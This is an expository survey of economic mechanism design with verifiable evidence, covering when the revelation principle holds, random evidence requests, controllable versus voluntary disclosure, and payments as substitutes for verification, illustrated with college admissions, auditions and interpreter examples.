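The result is connected to Green and Laffont's limited reports. Let "reporting θ′" mean naming θ′ and showing e\*(θ′), so that θ can report θ′ exactly when it has e\*(θ′). These reports always satisfy the nested range condition, because if θ can report θ′, it has all the evidence that θ′ has, so it can also report every type that θ′ can report. Conversely, if Green and Laffont's reports satisfy the nested range condition and we treat each report as an item of evidence, every type's own name is its maximal evidence, so the evidence is normal.

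Normality is slightly easier to satisfy because it does not depend on labels. Suppose strong applicants can show e2 as well as e3. The nested range condition still fails for the same reason as before, but the evidence is now normal because middling and strong applicants have the same two documents, and e3 is maximal for both.

Bull and Watson think that normality is common in practice, and they count this in favour of the nested range condition, which Singh and Wittman had considered too restrictive. Their case is convincing for paperwork, since people can usually hand over all the documents they have, but less so for auditions, interviews and hearings, where time is short. *Screening for breakthroughs* (2020) uses normality to simplify a problem in which an agent privately knows when a breakthrough arrived and can verifiably disclose it at once or later. Prompt disclosure is the most informative,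 so the evidence is normal, and the designer need only consider mechanisms in which the agent reports and discloses the breakthrough promptly.

Translating evidence into limited reports can still make a problem look easier than it is, because some items of evidence may not be maximal for any type. In another of Bull and Watson's examples, type X can show Q or R and type Y can show R or S. Q is maximal for X and S is maximal for Y, so neither type can report the other, and every aim appears achievable. But suppose X and Y want opposite outcomes and the designer wants to give each the one it dislikes. Whatever outcome follows R, one type wants it and will show R to get it, since both can, so the designer cannot achieve this aim.

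Ben-Porath and colleagues give a complete test, in two parts, for one agent with normal evidence. First, no type may prefer the intended outcome of another type whose maximal evidence it can show. Second, for every item that is not maximal evidence, the designer needs a deterrent, an outcome that no type with that item prefers to its own intended outcome. R has no deterrent in the example with X and Y. Lipman (2023), in *Hotelling Lectures*, notes that a designer can often punish "obvious deviations", such as a claim without the evidence that should go with it. In those cases the deterrents are available, and the problem takes Green and Laffont's form.

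### Asking for everything

The simplest source of normal evidence is an agent's freedom to show all the evidence it has. Deneckere and Severinov (2001) study such an agent in *Mechanism Design and Communication Costs*. The agent can send any number of messages from its message set, and sending one never makes it harder to send another. Agents with the same preferences but different message sets count as different types.

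They prove that any implementable social choice function is implementable by asking the agent to state its preferences and then send every message it can. If the agent sends a collection of messages that no type should send, the designer imposes an outcome that every type likes least, which they assume exists. An agent that lacks even one of another type's messages cannot complete the imitation. The designer therefore has to worry about type θ imitating θ′ only if θ has every message that θ′ has. With f(θ) as the outcome intended for θ, the requirement is

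u(f(θ), θ) ≥ u(f(θ′), θ) whenever M(θ′) ⊆ M(θ).

f is implementable if and only if this condition holds for every pair of types. Deneckere and Severinov (2008), in *Mechanism design with partial state verifiability*, call this kind of result an Extended Revelation Principle and apply it to settings with several agents.

In the college example, the middling applicant has two documents, one of which is the strong applicant's only document. No other type's full set of documents is available to anyone else, so the only requirement is that the middling applicant not prefer the strong applicant's outcome. When each applicant could send only one report, the college could achieve five of its eight possible aims. It can now achieve a sixth, admitting only middling applicants, by requiring both e2 and e3. It still cannot achieve the two aims that admit strong applicants and reject middling ones, because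 a middling applicant would withhold e2 and pass for strong.

Asking agents for every message they can send helps most when they can tell only small lies. Deneckere and Severinov describe a seller whose buyers can understate their valuation by at most one level. The nested range condition fails here, as it does with the college's one-level exaggerations. A level-two buyer can claim to be at level two or level one, but a level-three buyer cannot claim level one and so cannot fully imitate him. A level-two buyer can fully imitate a level-one buyer, whose only message is the truth. With ten levels, there are 90 ways for one type to imitate another, and this is the only one the seller has to guard against. In the best mechanism for the seller, only the level-two buyer pays less than the goods are worth to him.

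An agent who sends every message available to him may contradict himself. Deneckere and Severinov consider buyers with high or low valuations. Some are honest and can state only their true valuation, while others are strategic and can state either. If the seller asks only once and most buyers are honest, a strategic buyer with a high valuation claims a low one and buys an inefficiently small quantity. If the seller asks twice, honest buyers repeat themselves and strategic buyers give both answers. Under the seller's best plan, a high-valuation buyer who gives both answers gets the same quantity as an honest high-valuation buyer, at a lower price. The seller has to offer this discount because the strategic buyer could instead pass for a buyer with a low valuation.

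The seller can also do this without collecting contradictory statements, by using what Deneckere and Severinov call a password mechanism. Buyers state their valuation once, and anyone who says "low" can then choose between the small quantity and the large one at the discounted price. An honest buyer with a high valuation never sees this menu because he cannot say "low".

### When there is time for only one piece of evidence

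If players cannot show all their evidence, the order in which they speak and show it may matter. Bull and Watson prove this with an example in which two players both know the facts but only one has evidence.

Suppose a pianist and a singer want the same booking. The venue wants the pianist if she can play both classical music and blues, and otherwise it wants the singer. Both performers know what the pianist can play, but she has time to play only one piece at the audition.

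No mechanism works if the singer and the pianist have to act at the same time. By the weak revelation result, we can assume both report truthfully in equilibrium. Suppose a versatile pianist is supposed to say "both" and play a classical piece. The singer could lie and say she plays only classical music. To deter this lie, the venue must book the pianist when the singer says "only classical" and the pianist says "both" and plays a classical piece. But the venue would observe the same thing if the singer were honest and a purely classical pianist were lying, and then it must book the singer to deter the pianist's lie. The same conflict arises with blues if the versatile pianist is supposed to play a blues piece.

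The venue can solve the problem by making the singer speak first. The singer says whether the pianist plays only classical music, only blues, or both. If the singer names only one style, a pianist who can play both plays a piece in the other. The venue books the pianist if the singer admits that she can play both or if the pianist's piece proves the singer wrong. Otherwise it books the singer. The singer gains nothing by lying, and a pianist with only one style cannot refute a true statement. Neither piece refutes both possible lies, so the pianist needs to know which lie to refute.

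Lipman and Seppi found that very little evidence may be enough to reveal the truth when people with opposed interests speak in turn. Ben-Porath and colleagues adapt one of their examples, in which a judge must set damages. Only the defendant's lawyer has evidence, and she can show just one document, which rules out a single wrong figure. The plaintiff's lawyer names a figure first. If the true damages are $50,000 and he says $80,000, she shows the document that rules out $80,000 and names a lower figure, which the judge accepts. If he says $50,000, she has no document against it, and the judge awards that amount. He therefore does best to tell the truth, and the judge learns the exact damages.

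Bull and Watson prove that, when evidence is normal, presenting it in sequence brings no benefit. A player's maximal evidence refutes every lie that the player's other evidence could refute, so the player does not need to wait to find out which lie to answer.

### Three stages are enough if each player shows evidence once

Bull and Watson prove that a designer needs no more than three stages even when evidence is not normal, provided that each player shows evidence exactly once. The players first report their types privately to the mediator. The mediator then sends each player a private message, and finally the players all show their evidence at the same time.

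The construction starts from any longer procedure and one of its equilibria. After collecting the reports, the mediator works out how the old procedure would have unfolded if players of those types had followed their equilibrium strategies. He then tells each player only what that player would have known in the old procedure when it was time to show evidence. If everyone shows the evidence that fits their report, the mediator imposes the old outcome. Otherwise, he identifies the player who would have departed from the plan first and works out how the old procedure would have ended after that departure. Every lie or unexpected piece of evidence in the new mechanism therefore has the same result as something the player could have done in the old one. If the players all know one another's types, the mediator does not need to send private messages, and the opening reports can be public.

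Bull and Watson compare this to a trial, in which each side first makes claims about what happened and then presents its evidence. According to *Score-based mechanisms* (2024), Bull showed in 2008 that the three-stage form still suffices when showing evidence has a moderate cost.

### Why a random request deters more lies than a fixed one

With one agent, the mediator's message amounts to a request for a particular piece of evidence. The request matters when it is random, because the agent can't predict it from the type it reports. If the reported type fully determines the request, the message is unnecessary, since the agent already knows what the designer will ask for.

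Ben-Porath and colleagues illustrate this with three types, which have the same structure as the three pianists. Type t1 has only item m1, type t2 has only item m2, and type t3 has both but can show only one. The designer wants to pay $1 to t3 and nothing to the others. If anyone who claims to be t3 has to show m1, t1 can make the claim, show m1 and collect the dollar. If the designer asks for m2 instead, t2 can do the same.

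Suppose instead that the designer tosses a coin after hearing the claim and asks for m1 or m2 with equal probability. An agent who shows the requested item gets $1, and one who fails to do so pays a fine of $10. Type t3 can always comply and gets $1. If t1 claims to be t3, it expects

½ × $1 − ½ × $10 = −$4.50,

so it prefers to tell the truth and get nothing, and the same is true of t2. By accepting the risk of either request, t3 proves that it has both items while showing only one. If the agent cares only about the average payoff, a fine of $1 would be enough to remove any gain from lying. Nobody pays the fine in equilibrium, but Ben-Porath and colleagues consider large fines like this one unnatural in many settings.

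Random requests can help even when fines are impossible. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, were the first to recognise their importance. They study a speaker who always wants a listener to accept and a listener who wants to accept only some types. The listener can check only one fact and can punish a liar only by rejecting him, so he has to tolerate some mistakes and tries to make them as rare as possible.

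In one of their examples, three facts are each good or bad, and all eight combinations are equally likely. The facts could be a worker's records in three previous jobs, where a new employer wants to hire anyone with at least two good records but has time to call only one previous employer. The best fixed rule is to hire anyone who can point to a good record in the first or second job. This rule makes two mistakes among the eight types, hiring the worker whose only good record is in the first job and the worker whose only good record is in the second.

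The employer can do better by asking the worker to name two good jobs and checking one of them at random. Workers with at least two good jobs always pass. A worker with exactly one good job names it and one other, and passes half the time. There are three such types, so the expected number of mistakes is 1.5, and the probability of a mistake falls from 1/4 to 3/16.

Glazer and Rubinstein also prove that no rule does better. The employer should accept a worker with good records in only the first two jobs and turn away the two workers who have a good record in just one of those jobs. After hearing the first worker's claim, the employer either turns him away or accepts him on evidence that one of the other two could also have offered. The probabilities of a mistake for these three workers must therefore add up to at least 1, and the same is true for the other two pairs of jobs. Adding the three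 inequalities counts each worker with one good record twice and each worker with two good records once, so the expected number of mistakes across all the workers is at least 1.5. A fixed rule makes a whole number of mistakes, so it must make at least two.

The advantage of randomness can be larger. Suppose that a judge wants to release a suspect only if two witness statements conflict, and has time to investigate only one witness. If each statement has ten equally likely versions, checking a witness at random produces an average of 5 mistakes among the 100 combinations, while any fixed rule produces at least 9. Randomness brings no benefit in some other problems, such as when there are two facts, all types are equally likely, and the listener wants to accept whenever the average of the two values is high enough. With two facts, he never needs more randomness than one toss of a fair coin,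 with each side assigned either to rejecting the speaker or to checking a particular fact.

### When punishments are missing or evidence has yet to be found

The availability of punishments also matters in Deneckere and Severinov's 2008 article, which covers agents who cannot send every combination of their messages. If the designer has a punishment for each agent, considering a "Revelation Game" is enough to find everything that any mechanism could implement. In this game, the agents first choose from menus of rules for setting the outcome, and the mediator then asks each of them for particular messages as verification. If there is no punishment for some agent, procedures in which agents reveal their evidence gradually can implement more than a Revelation Game can. Deneckere and Severinov see this as a foundation for a theory of debate. This result does not contradict Bull and Watson's three-stage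 theorem, which assumes that each player shows evidence only once.

All these results take the agent's evidence as given. In *Mechanism design for acquisition of/stochastic evidence*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2026) let the agent search for evidence, with uncertain results. The general mechanism then has seven stages. The agent reports a type, the designer requests a particular kind of search, and the agent carries out a search. The agent then reports what it has found, the designer proposes an item to show, the agent shows an item, and the designer chooses the outcome. In general, the designer may need all seven stages to get the best result.

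They also give a condition under which every possible set of findings has a best item, which the designer can always ask for without changing the outcome. The agent then need not report its findings, and the designer need not propose an item. In their example, an employee takes a test of productivity and can show the employer the full result or any lower figure. The full result is the best item, even if the employee wants to appear less productive.

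## Does the principle hold again if showing evidence is counted as part of the outcome?

Bull and Watson treat showing evidence as an action by the agent, separate from the outcome the designer chooses, so they had to prove new versions of the revelation principle. Strausz counts the evidence the agent shows as part of the outcome, and the original principle then applies again, whatever evidence each type has. The college can offer a strong applicant "a place, on presentation of the exam certificate", and an applicant without the certificate gains nothing by claiming to be strong.

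This approach combines two older ideas. In 1967, Harsanyi replaced "this type cannot do that" with "this type can do that, but its payoff would be ruinous". Myerson's general revelation principle of 1982 covers what people do as well as what they say. In Myerson's framework, a mechanism may fix an action, as the rules of an auction fix what the winner pays, or only recommend one and leave the choice to the player. A theorist who treats showing evidence as an action therefore has to decide whether a contract can fix it. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz work out both cases and find that the designer can sometimes achieve more when a contract can fix what evidence is shown.

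### Replacing "cannot" with a ruinous cost

An extended outcome is a pair (x, e), where x is an ordinary outcome and e is the item of evidence that the agent shows. As before, u(x, θ) is the utility of x to type θ, and E(θ) is the set of items that type θ can show. The extended utility function is

U(x, e, θ) = u(x, θ) if e is in E(θ), and

U(x, e, θ) = u(x, θ) − c if it is not,

where c is a large penalty. On paper, every type can now choose every pair. A type that lacks e will never choose a pair that includes it, so behaviour is the same as if the choice were impossible. But all types now have the same choices and differ only in how much they like them, as Harsanyi's theory and the classical proof require.

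At the ticket counter, the direct mechanism failed because it gave the student price to anyone who reported being a student. The extended mechanism also requires anyone who makes that report to show a student card. A buyer without a card would incur the penalty c if he claimed to be a student, so he reports truthfully and pays the full price.

The classical proof now works at the step where it broke down. Suppose that in some mechanism type θ gets the outcome f(θ) and shows e(θ). The new direct mechanism assigns the pair (f(θ), e(θ)) to the report θ. If type θ reports θ′ instead and has e(θ′), it gets a pair it could have had in the old mechanism by saying and showing what θ′ did, but chose not to. If it lacks e(θ′), it incurs the penalty.

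### An honest mechanism for the college

In the college example, only weak applicants (θ1), whom the college wants to reject, have document e1. Only middling (θ2) and strong (θ3) applicants, whom it wants to admit, have e3. Strausz assigns (x1, e1) to the report θ1 and (x2, e3) to both θ2 and θ3. In Green and Laffont's notation, where documents are named after types, the pairs for θ1, θ2 and θ3 are (x1, θ1), (x2, θ3) and (x2, θ3).

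Utilities in this example range from 5 to 15, so a penalty of 10 cancels any possible gain from a lie. The payoffs are then:

| Report | Extended outcome | Payoff to θ1 | Payoff to θ2 | Payoff to θ3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ1 | (x1, e1) | 10 | −5 | 0 |
| θ2 or θ3 | (x2, e3) | 5 | 10 | 15 |

Every type does best by telling the truth, and the college admits the same people as before.

Strausz also translates the extended mechanism back into a rule about messages. The college accepts only three combinations of claim and document: "weak" with e1, "middling" with e3 and "strong" with e3. He proves that this translation works in both directions for any problem with one agent. Green and Laffont's mechanisms therefore lacked only cheap talk and the ability to refuse some reports. A designer who adds both can implement everything that an extended mechanism can.

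### Evidence that a contract can dictate

Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz call evidence controllable if a contract can dictate which item the agent shows. By reporting a type, the agent in effect chooses a contract from a menu, and each contract specifies both what the designer provides and what the agent must show. Similarly, a mobile phone customer can choose any plan but cannot combine one plan's allowance with another's price.

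If nothing is random, the designer can implement f with such a menu if and only if there is a choice of e(θ) from E(θ) for each type such that

u(f(θ), θ) ≥ u(f(θ′), θ) whenever e(θ′) is in E(θ).

So each type must be content with its own contract compared with every other contract whose evidence it has.

With non-controllable evidence, the designer can recommend an item and make the outcome depend on what the agent shows, but the agent still decides what to show. Economists use the term moral hazard for problems that arise when a contract cannot dictate an action, usually because nobody else can observe it. Here everyone can observe the action, but the agent remains free to choose it. The direct mechanism therefore needs a recommended item e(θ′) for each report θ′, and a rule g(θ′, e) that gives an outcome for every item e the agent might show. An honest agent who follows the recommendation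 must get the intended outcome, so g(θ, e(θ)) = f(θ). The agent will be honest and obedient if

u(f(θ), θ) ≥ u(g(θ′, e), θ) for every report θ′ and every item e in E(θ).

There are more inequalities than before because the agent can combine any lie with any item of evidence it has. With one agent and no randomness, the agent can predict the recommendation from its own report, so the designer can leave the recommendation out. The mechanism is then a rule that maps a claim and an item to an outcome. Bull and Watson, and separately Deneckere and Severinov, had already found this form. Both pairs reached it without Harsanyi's penalty, but Bull and Watson described their weak revelation result as a version of a proposition in Myerson's 1982 article.

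The two sets of inequalities differ by one requirement. When evidence is not controllable, every item needs a deterrent, an outcome that no type with the item prefers to its own intended outcome. If the designer asks some type to show an item, that type's intended outcome already serves as the deterrent, since no other type with the item can be allowed to prefer it. The requirement can therefore add a constraint only for items that the designer never asks for.

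These conditions also make it easy to check whether a given aim is achievable. For each type, the designer looks for one item that would not let anyone else obtain a tempting outcome, and the choice for one type does not restrict the choice for another. If evidence is not controllable, the designer then looks for a deterrent for each remaining item. With 100 types, 100 items and two outcomes, this takes at most about a million comparisons. The recognition problem that Auletta and colleagues proved NP-hard becomes easy when the agent can make claims as well as show evidence. In Green and Laffont's model, the choices for different types restrict one another because a report leads to the same outcome for everyone who sends it, whereas the same document can lead to different outcomes when claims accompany it.

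Finding the best aim can still be hard. In the MinSAT problem, every applicant wants a place. The applicants' claims don't help the college, because anyone whose document could secure a place would make whatever claim was needed to get it.

### An aim that requires control

Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz use a small example to show that control can matter. There are two types and two outcomes, with these utilities:

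| Outcome | Utility to θ1 | Utility to θ2 |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | 1 |
| x2 | 1 | 0 |

Type θ1 can show e1, which proves its type, or e0, which proves nothing. Type θ2 can show e2, which proves its type, or e0. The designer wants to give x1 to θ1 and x2 to θ2, but each type prefers the outcome meant for the other.

For example, suppose an agency has hired an interpreter who speaks either French or Spanish, and wants to put a French speaker at the French desk (x1) and a Spanish speaker at the Spanish desk (x2). A speaker of either language would prefer the other desk, where they would have little to do. The interpreter can prove which language they know by speaking it, or stay silent (e0).

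If the interpreter is free to stay silent, the agency has to decide where to put a silent interpreter. A Spanish speaker will stay silent if that leads to the French desk, and a French speaker will if it leads to the Spanish desk. Asking which language the interpreter speaks does not help, because a silent interpreter can give either answer. A lottery does not help either. If silence leads to the French desk with probability p, then silence is worth p to a Spanish speaker and 1 − p to a French speaker. Each type is supposed to get zero, but p and 1 − p cannot both be zero.

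If the agency can dictate what the interpreter shows, it offers two contracts. One assigns the French desk and requires the interpreter to speak French, and the other assigns the Spanish desk and requires Spanish. A French speaker would like the Spanish desk but cannot meet its condition, so they choose the French desk. A Spanish speaker chooses the Spanish desk for the same reason. An interpreter who signs either contract and then says nothing is in breach of it.

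The aim in Bull and Watson's example with types X and Y is impossible for the same reason: the agent is free to show R.

Control helps the designer only by letting them rule out items such as silence. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz prove that, without randomisation, a designer can implement an aim with controllable evidence if and only if they can implement it with non-controllable evidence after removing some items from the problem, leaving every type with at least one. This is why refusing the report θ2 helped in Strausz's variation on the college example. A designer who relies on cheap talk never needs this power, because they can give an unwanted message the same outcome as another message. Everyone could already send that other message, so no one gains a new opportunity. With evidence, the types that can show the unwanted item may be unable to show the other one, so giving both items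 the same outcome may give those types a new opportunity.

Control also makes it possible to exclude types when participation is voluntary. A type will stay away if every contract requires evidence it lacks.

### When control adds nothing

Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz give two conditions, either of which is enough to make control worthless in mechanisms without randomisation. One concerns only the evidence. It requires every item e to have a "weakest type", meaning a type t such that anyone who has e also has everything that t has. In symbols, for every type θ,

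if e ∈ E(θ), then E(t) ⊆ E(θ).

When an item of evidence e has a weakest type t, the designer does not need to ban e and can instead assign t's intended outcome to anyone who shows it. Nobody will gain by showing e, because anyone who has it could already have passed for t.

Silence has no weakest type in the interpreter example, because each type also speaks a language that the other doesn't. If we add a third type who speaks neither language and can only stay silent, that type is the weakest for silence, so control should no longer help. The agency has to put this interpreter at one of the desks, and the contract can require only silence. Whichever desk it is, someone who speaks French or Spanish will pretend to speak neither language to get it. Control adds nothing because the agency's original aim is now impossible even with binding contracts.

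The condition resembles normality, but it requires every item of evidence to have a weakest type, whereas normality requires every type to have maximal evidence. The original interpreter example satisfies only normality. The example of the three pianists, who can play classical music, blues or both, satisfies only the weakest-type condition, because each specialist is the weakest type for their own style but the one who plays both has no maximal evidence.

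Green and Laffont's nested range condition implies both. So does the evidence structure Dye introduced in 1985. In that structure, the agent either can prove a fact completely or has no evidence about it, and can always stay silent. Economists often use it to model what companies disclose to investors. In the college example, e2 has no weakest type, since weak and middling applicants both have it and no type has e2 alone. e2 is also the document the designer had to refuse in Strausz's variation.

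The other condition concerns only preferences. It requires an outcome that no type prefers to any other. The designer can attach this outcome to every unwanted item, and nobody will want to show one. If the agency could also dismiss the interpreter, and both types would prefer either desk to dismissal, it could dismiss anyone who stayed silent. Each type would then speak its own language and go to the right desk, without a binding contract.

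This condition holds whenever all types rank the outcomes the same way, so control did not help the college in its original problem, where every applicant prefers a place to a rejection. The condition also holds when the designer can demand a large enough payment from anyone who shows the wrong item. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz think contract theorists have given little attention to the difference between observing an action and dictating it because money usually makes that difference unimportant.

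Each condition is also necessary in a limited sense. Control helps for some preferences if some item has no weakest type, and for some evidence structure if no outcome is worst for every type. In the 2025 version of their paper, Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz add that many mechanism design settings naturally satisfy conditions under which neither control nor randomisation helps. In those settings, a theorist can analyse a simple menu of contracts even if nobody could enforce it, because a mechanism with voluntary disclosure would achieve the same outcomes.

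### When randomisation adds nothing

If evidence is controllable, the contract can fix the outcome but choose at random which of the reported type's items the agent must show. Suppose the reported type has n items, each equally likely to be requested. A liar who lacks at least one of them will be asked for a missing item with probability at least 1/n, so a penalty n times as large as the gap between the best and worst utilities outweighs any gain. θ can then gain by imitating θ′ only if θ has all the evidence θ′ has, as in Deneckere and Severinov's result for agents who can show everything they have.

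With random contracts, the college could admit only middling applicants even if each applicant can show just one document. It would require anyone who claims to be middling to show either e2 or e3, which the college would choose at random, since weak applicants lack e3 and strong applicants lack e2.

This randomisation is unnecessary when evidence is normal, because each type can show its maximal evidence. Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz prove that whenever evidence is controllable but not normal, there are preferences for which a random contract can achieve an aim that no fixed contract can.

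Normality is not enough when evidence is non-controllable. They show this with three types, each of which can prove its type or stay silent, and three outcomes with these utilities:

| Outcome | Utility to θ1 | Utility to θ2 | Utility to θ3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| x2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| x3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The designer wants to give x1 to θ1, x2 to θ2 and x3 to θ3, which is each type's second choice. Any fixed outcome for silence is the first choice of one type, which would then stay silent. But if silence leads to a lottery that gives each outcome with probability 1/3, it is worth 5/3 to every type, less than the 2 they get by proving their type. Nobody stays silent, so the lottery is never held. A lottery would not help the agency with two interpreters, because each is supposed to get the worse of the two desks, and no lottery between the desks could be worse than that.

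If normality holds together with either of the two conditions above, neither control nor randomisation helps the designer. Without normality, even both conditions together are not enough, as the pianist example shows. Suppose an employer wants to give the job to the versatile pianist and a consolation prize to the two specialists, and each pianist has time for one piece. Every pianist values the job at 4, the prize at 3 and getting nothing at 0. The employer can ask anyone who claims to be versatile for a classical or a blues piece with equal probability, and give nothing to those who fail. A specialist who makes the claim expects ½ × 4 + ½ × 0 = 2, so prefers to be honest and take the prize. The employer needs the random request for this, but not control.

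Suppose the employer can give only the job or the prize. A specialist who makes the claim and fails still gets the prize, so loses nothing by trying. No random request will deter the lie; only an outside penalty, such as a fine for breach of contract, can. Control therefore adds something, even though each piece has a weakest type and the prize is the worst outcome for everyone.

### More than one agent

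Myerson's principle and the definitions of extended outcomes and control apply to any number of agents. With more than one agent, however, recommendations may no longer be redundant when evidence is non-controllable. In the example of the pianist and the singer, a mediator who has heard the singer's claim can recommend the piece that would refute it.

Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz point out that when there is more than one agent, an agent may learn from a recommendation that someone else has lied. Bayesian Nash equilibrium puts little restriction on what the agent does next, because no such discovery happens in equilibrium. The others' honesty may therefore depend on a reaction that this agent would have no reason to carry out.

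When evidence is controllable, contracts fully determine what agents show, so one stage of evidence is enough for any number of agents, provided that they could present all of their evidence at once. When evidence is not controllable, designers may gain by having agents show it in turn, as Deneckere and Severinov found.

### Is showing evidence the agent's own choice?

Bull and Watson had noted that a theorist could include showing the rare coin in the outcome and assign a very large negative payoff to showing a coin that the finder does not have. But the finder still decides whether to show the coin, so the theorist would have to consider only mechanisms in which showing it depends on the finder's own actions and he can always avoid it. They found it simpler to treat showing the coin as an action from the start.

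The non-controllable version of the extended model satisfies both restrictions and leads to the same mechanisms and implementable social choice functions as Bull and Watson's approach, so the disagreement here is about description. The claim that the revelation principle "fails" in the original college example is also about description, since the college can admit the same applicants whether we say that middling applicants lie or that they truthfully report their type and show e3.

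The new description also leaves some of the difficulty that Bull and Watson identified. In their audition example, the designer still has to work out which piece the versatile pianist should play for each aim, because an extended mechanism must specify an item as well as an outcome. Without normality, the restored principle implies that a suitable item exists for each type but does not identify it. Its advantage is that theorists can use standard tools without first checking a condition on the evidence.

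The disagreement about controllable evidence is more substantive, because the penalty c plays a different role there. When evidence is non-controllable, the penalty only represents the fact that people cannot show what they do not have, so nobody has to enforce it. When evidence is controllable, the penalty also punishes people who have the required item and refuse to show it. A French speaker who signs the contract for the French desk and then stays silent has to end up worse off than at either desk. If the agency can only assign desks, a court or some other authority has to impose the punishment. Control thus gives the designer an outcome that is worse for everyone than any in the original problem, and it solves the interpreter problem for the same reason that the threat of dismissal does.

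Whether such a punishment is a reasonable assumption depends on the setting. A loan agreement can require a borrower to supply audited accounts and treat a refusal as a default. Strausz accepts that mechanisms that force people to present evidence may be "too coercive" in some settings, and mentions the right to remain silent. A court that has to respect that right must still reach some verdict when a defendant says nothing, just as the agency must find a desk for a silent interpreter. Ben-Porath and colleagues' doubt about large fines also applies here.

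Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz reply that whether such contracts can be enforced is often a political decision. Knowing when control has value can then help lawmakers see where that decision matters. In a problem with one agent and no randomisation, the decision can matter only if some item has no weakest type and no outcome is worst for everyone.

The power to dictate evidence can also be unnecessary in a more demanding problem. In *Implementation with Evidence*, Kartik and Tercieux (2012) require every equilibrium of a mechanism to produce the intended outcome when all the players know the facts but the designer does not. They agree with Bull and Watson that a mechanism cannot force anyone to submit evidence, but they derive a necessary condition for success by imagining a planner who chooses both the outcome and the evidence. They prove that the same condition is sufficient with voluntary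 evidence if there are at least three players and, whatever the outcome, at least two of them would prefer a different one. Kartik and Tercieux call this result unexpected because the actual designer lacks the imagined planner's power to choose the evidence.

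## What changes when agents can be paid, or when lies are costly or only sometimes caught?

Green and Laffont's model has no payments, and every lie in it is either free or impossible. In practice, a college can charge fees, a forged certificate costs something, and a check catches only some forgeries. Payments make honest mechanisms work more often, because the designer can charge for a report that too many types can send. When lies are costly or risky, a number for each lie replaces the list M(θ), and the nested range condition becomes an inequality between those numbers.

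### Putting a price on each report

Suppose the designer can attach a charge p(θ) to the report θ, and the agent's payoff is its utility from the outcome minus the charge. A mechanism that gives every type its intended outcome f(θ) is then truthful if

u(f(θ), θ) − p(θ) ≥ u(f(θ′), θ) − p(θ′) for every θ′ in M(θ).

In the college example, a weak applicant (θ1) values a place at 15 and a rejection at 10, and so would gain 5 by claiming to be middling (θ2). The college can remove this gain by charging 5 for the reports θ2 and θ3 and nothing for θ1. The weak applicant then gets 10 from either report. The middling applicant pays 5 for a place whether they tell the truth or claim to be strong, and the strong applicant can only tell the truth. No one gains by lying, and the college admits the people it wants. However, a place is worth exactly 5 more than a rejection to every type, so the charge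 takes the whole benefit of admission, whereas the mechanism that relied on a lie admitted the same people free.

Auletta and colleagues give a general test for whether suitable charges exist. They draw an arrow for each lie that a type can tell and label it with the utility the type would gain from that lie if there were no charges, counting a loss as a negative gain. Charges can make f truthful if and only if no closed loop of arrows has a positive total gain.

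An arrow from θ to θ′ with a gain of 5 means that the report θ′ must cost at least 5 more than the report θ. Around a loop, the changes in the charge cancel out, so the gains cannot add up to more than zero. Conversely, if no loop has a positive total, the designer can set p(θ) equal to the largest total gain along any route that ends at θ, counting the route that stays put as zero. Any route to θ can be extended along an arrow to θ′, so p(θ′) is at least p(θ) plus the gain on that arrow, as truthfulness requires. For the college, the arrow from θ1 to θ2 has a gain of 5 and the arrow from θ2 to θ3 has a gain of 0, so the charges are 0, 5 and 5.

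The college's applicants can only exaggerate, so their lies form no loops. Whenever lies form no loops, payments can implement every aim, a result Auletta and colleagues credit to Singh and Wittman. This includes aims that no mechanism could achieve without payments. For example, the college can admit strong applicants and reject middling ones by charging 5 for the report θ3 and nothing for other reports.

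### A lie that no charge can replace

Suppose middling applicants can also pass for weak ones, so that M(θ1) = {θ1, θ2}, M(θ2) = {θ1, θ2, θ3} and M(θ3) = {θ3}. The college still wants x1 (rejection) for θ1 and x2 (a place) for the others. A weak applicant now values a place at 5 more than a rejection, and a middling applicant at only 2 more.

The report θ2 must cost at least 5 more than the report θ1 to stop weak applicants from claiming to be middling, but at most 2 more to stop middling applicants from claiming to be weak. No charges satisfy both requirements, since the loop from θ1 to θ2 and back has a positive total gain of 5 − 2 = 3.

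A mechanism that relies on a lie still works. The college gives a free place to anyone who reports θ3, rejects anyone who reports θ1 and imposes a large fine on anyone who reports θ2. The weak applicant cannot report θ3, so he tells the truth to avoid the fine, while the middling applicant claims to be strong. Rejecting those who report θ2 would work as well as fining them, so the mechanism needs no money. It sorts applicants correctly because the middling applicant can report θ3 and the weak one cannot. Charges fail because they sort applicants by how much they would pay for a place, and here the college wants to reject those who would pay most.

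Yu (2011), in *Mechanism design with partial verification and revelation principle*, showed that, with payments, the revelation principle holds exactly when the permitted lies satisfy a condition called strong decomposability. The condition applies to any two types that are linked in both directions, meaning that a chain of permitted lies leads from each to the other. Such types must be able to report each other, and their message sets must be the same. Kephart and Conitzer point out that the second requirement implies the first. Yu's result corrected an earlier claim by Auletta and colleagues that, with payments, the principle holds exactly when a reduced version of the diagram of permitted lies satisfies the nested range condition.

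In the example above, θ1 and θ2 can report each other, but only θ2 can report θ3, so the condition fails. In the original college example, no two types are linked in both directions, so the condition holds and the college never needs anyone to lie if it can use payments.

The nested range condition, as Green and Laffont stated it, guarantees the revelation principle even when payments are allowed. If the message sets are nested, two types linked in both directions can each report everything the other can, which is all that Yu requires. Auletta and colleagues remark in their published correction that "not even" the nested range condition guarantees the principle with payments, but this makes sense only for the condition on the reduced diagram. The correction leaves the hardness results intact, including the result that deciding whether an aim is implementable is still NP-hard with payments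 when lies can form loops.

### Replacing payments with checks

A designer who cannot use payments may be able to block lies instead. In *Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money*, Ceppi, Kash and Frongillo (2019) start from a rule under which payments could make agents report truthfully, and ask which lies the designer would have to block to get truthful reports without payments. They call a lie harmless if the agent could never benefit from it, and the designer does not need to check for harmless lies.

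Suppose a government wants to give a licence to any company that values it at $50,000 or more. It can do this by charging $50,000. If it can't charge, every company would claim a high value, but none could gain by understating its value, so the government needs to block only overstatements. Ceppi and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a government auctions licences to sell goods in different cities and can check whether the winner has enough stock to justify its bid. Blocking overbids is enough to replace payments if each company wants one particular set of cities, but not if a company would accept any of several sets. Checks are also a poorer substitute for payments when the rule can assign outcomes at random, because far fewer lies are then harmless.

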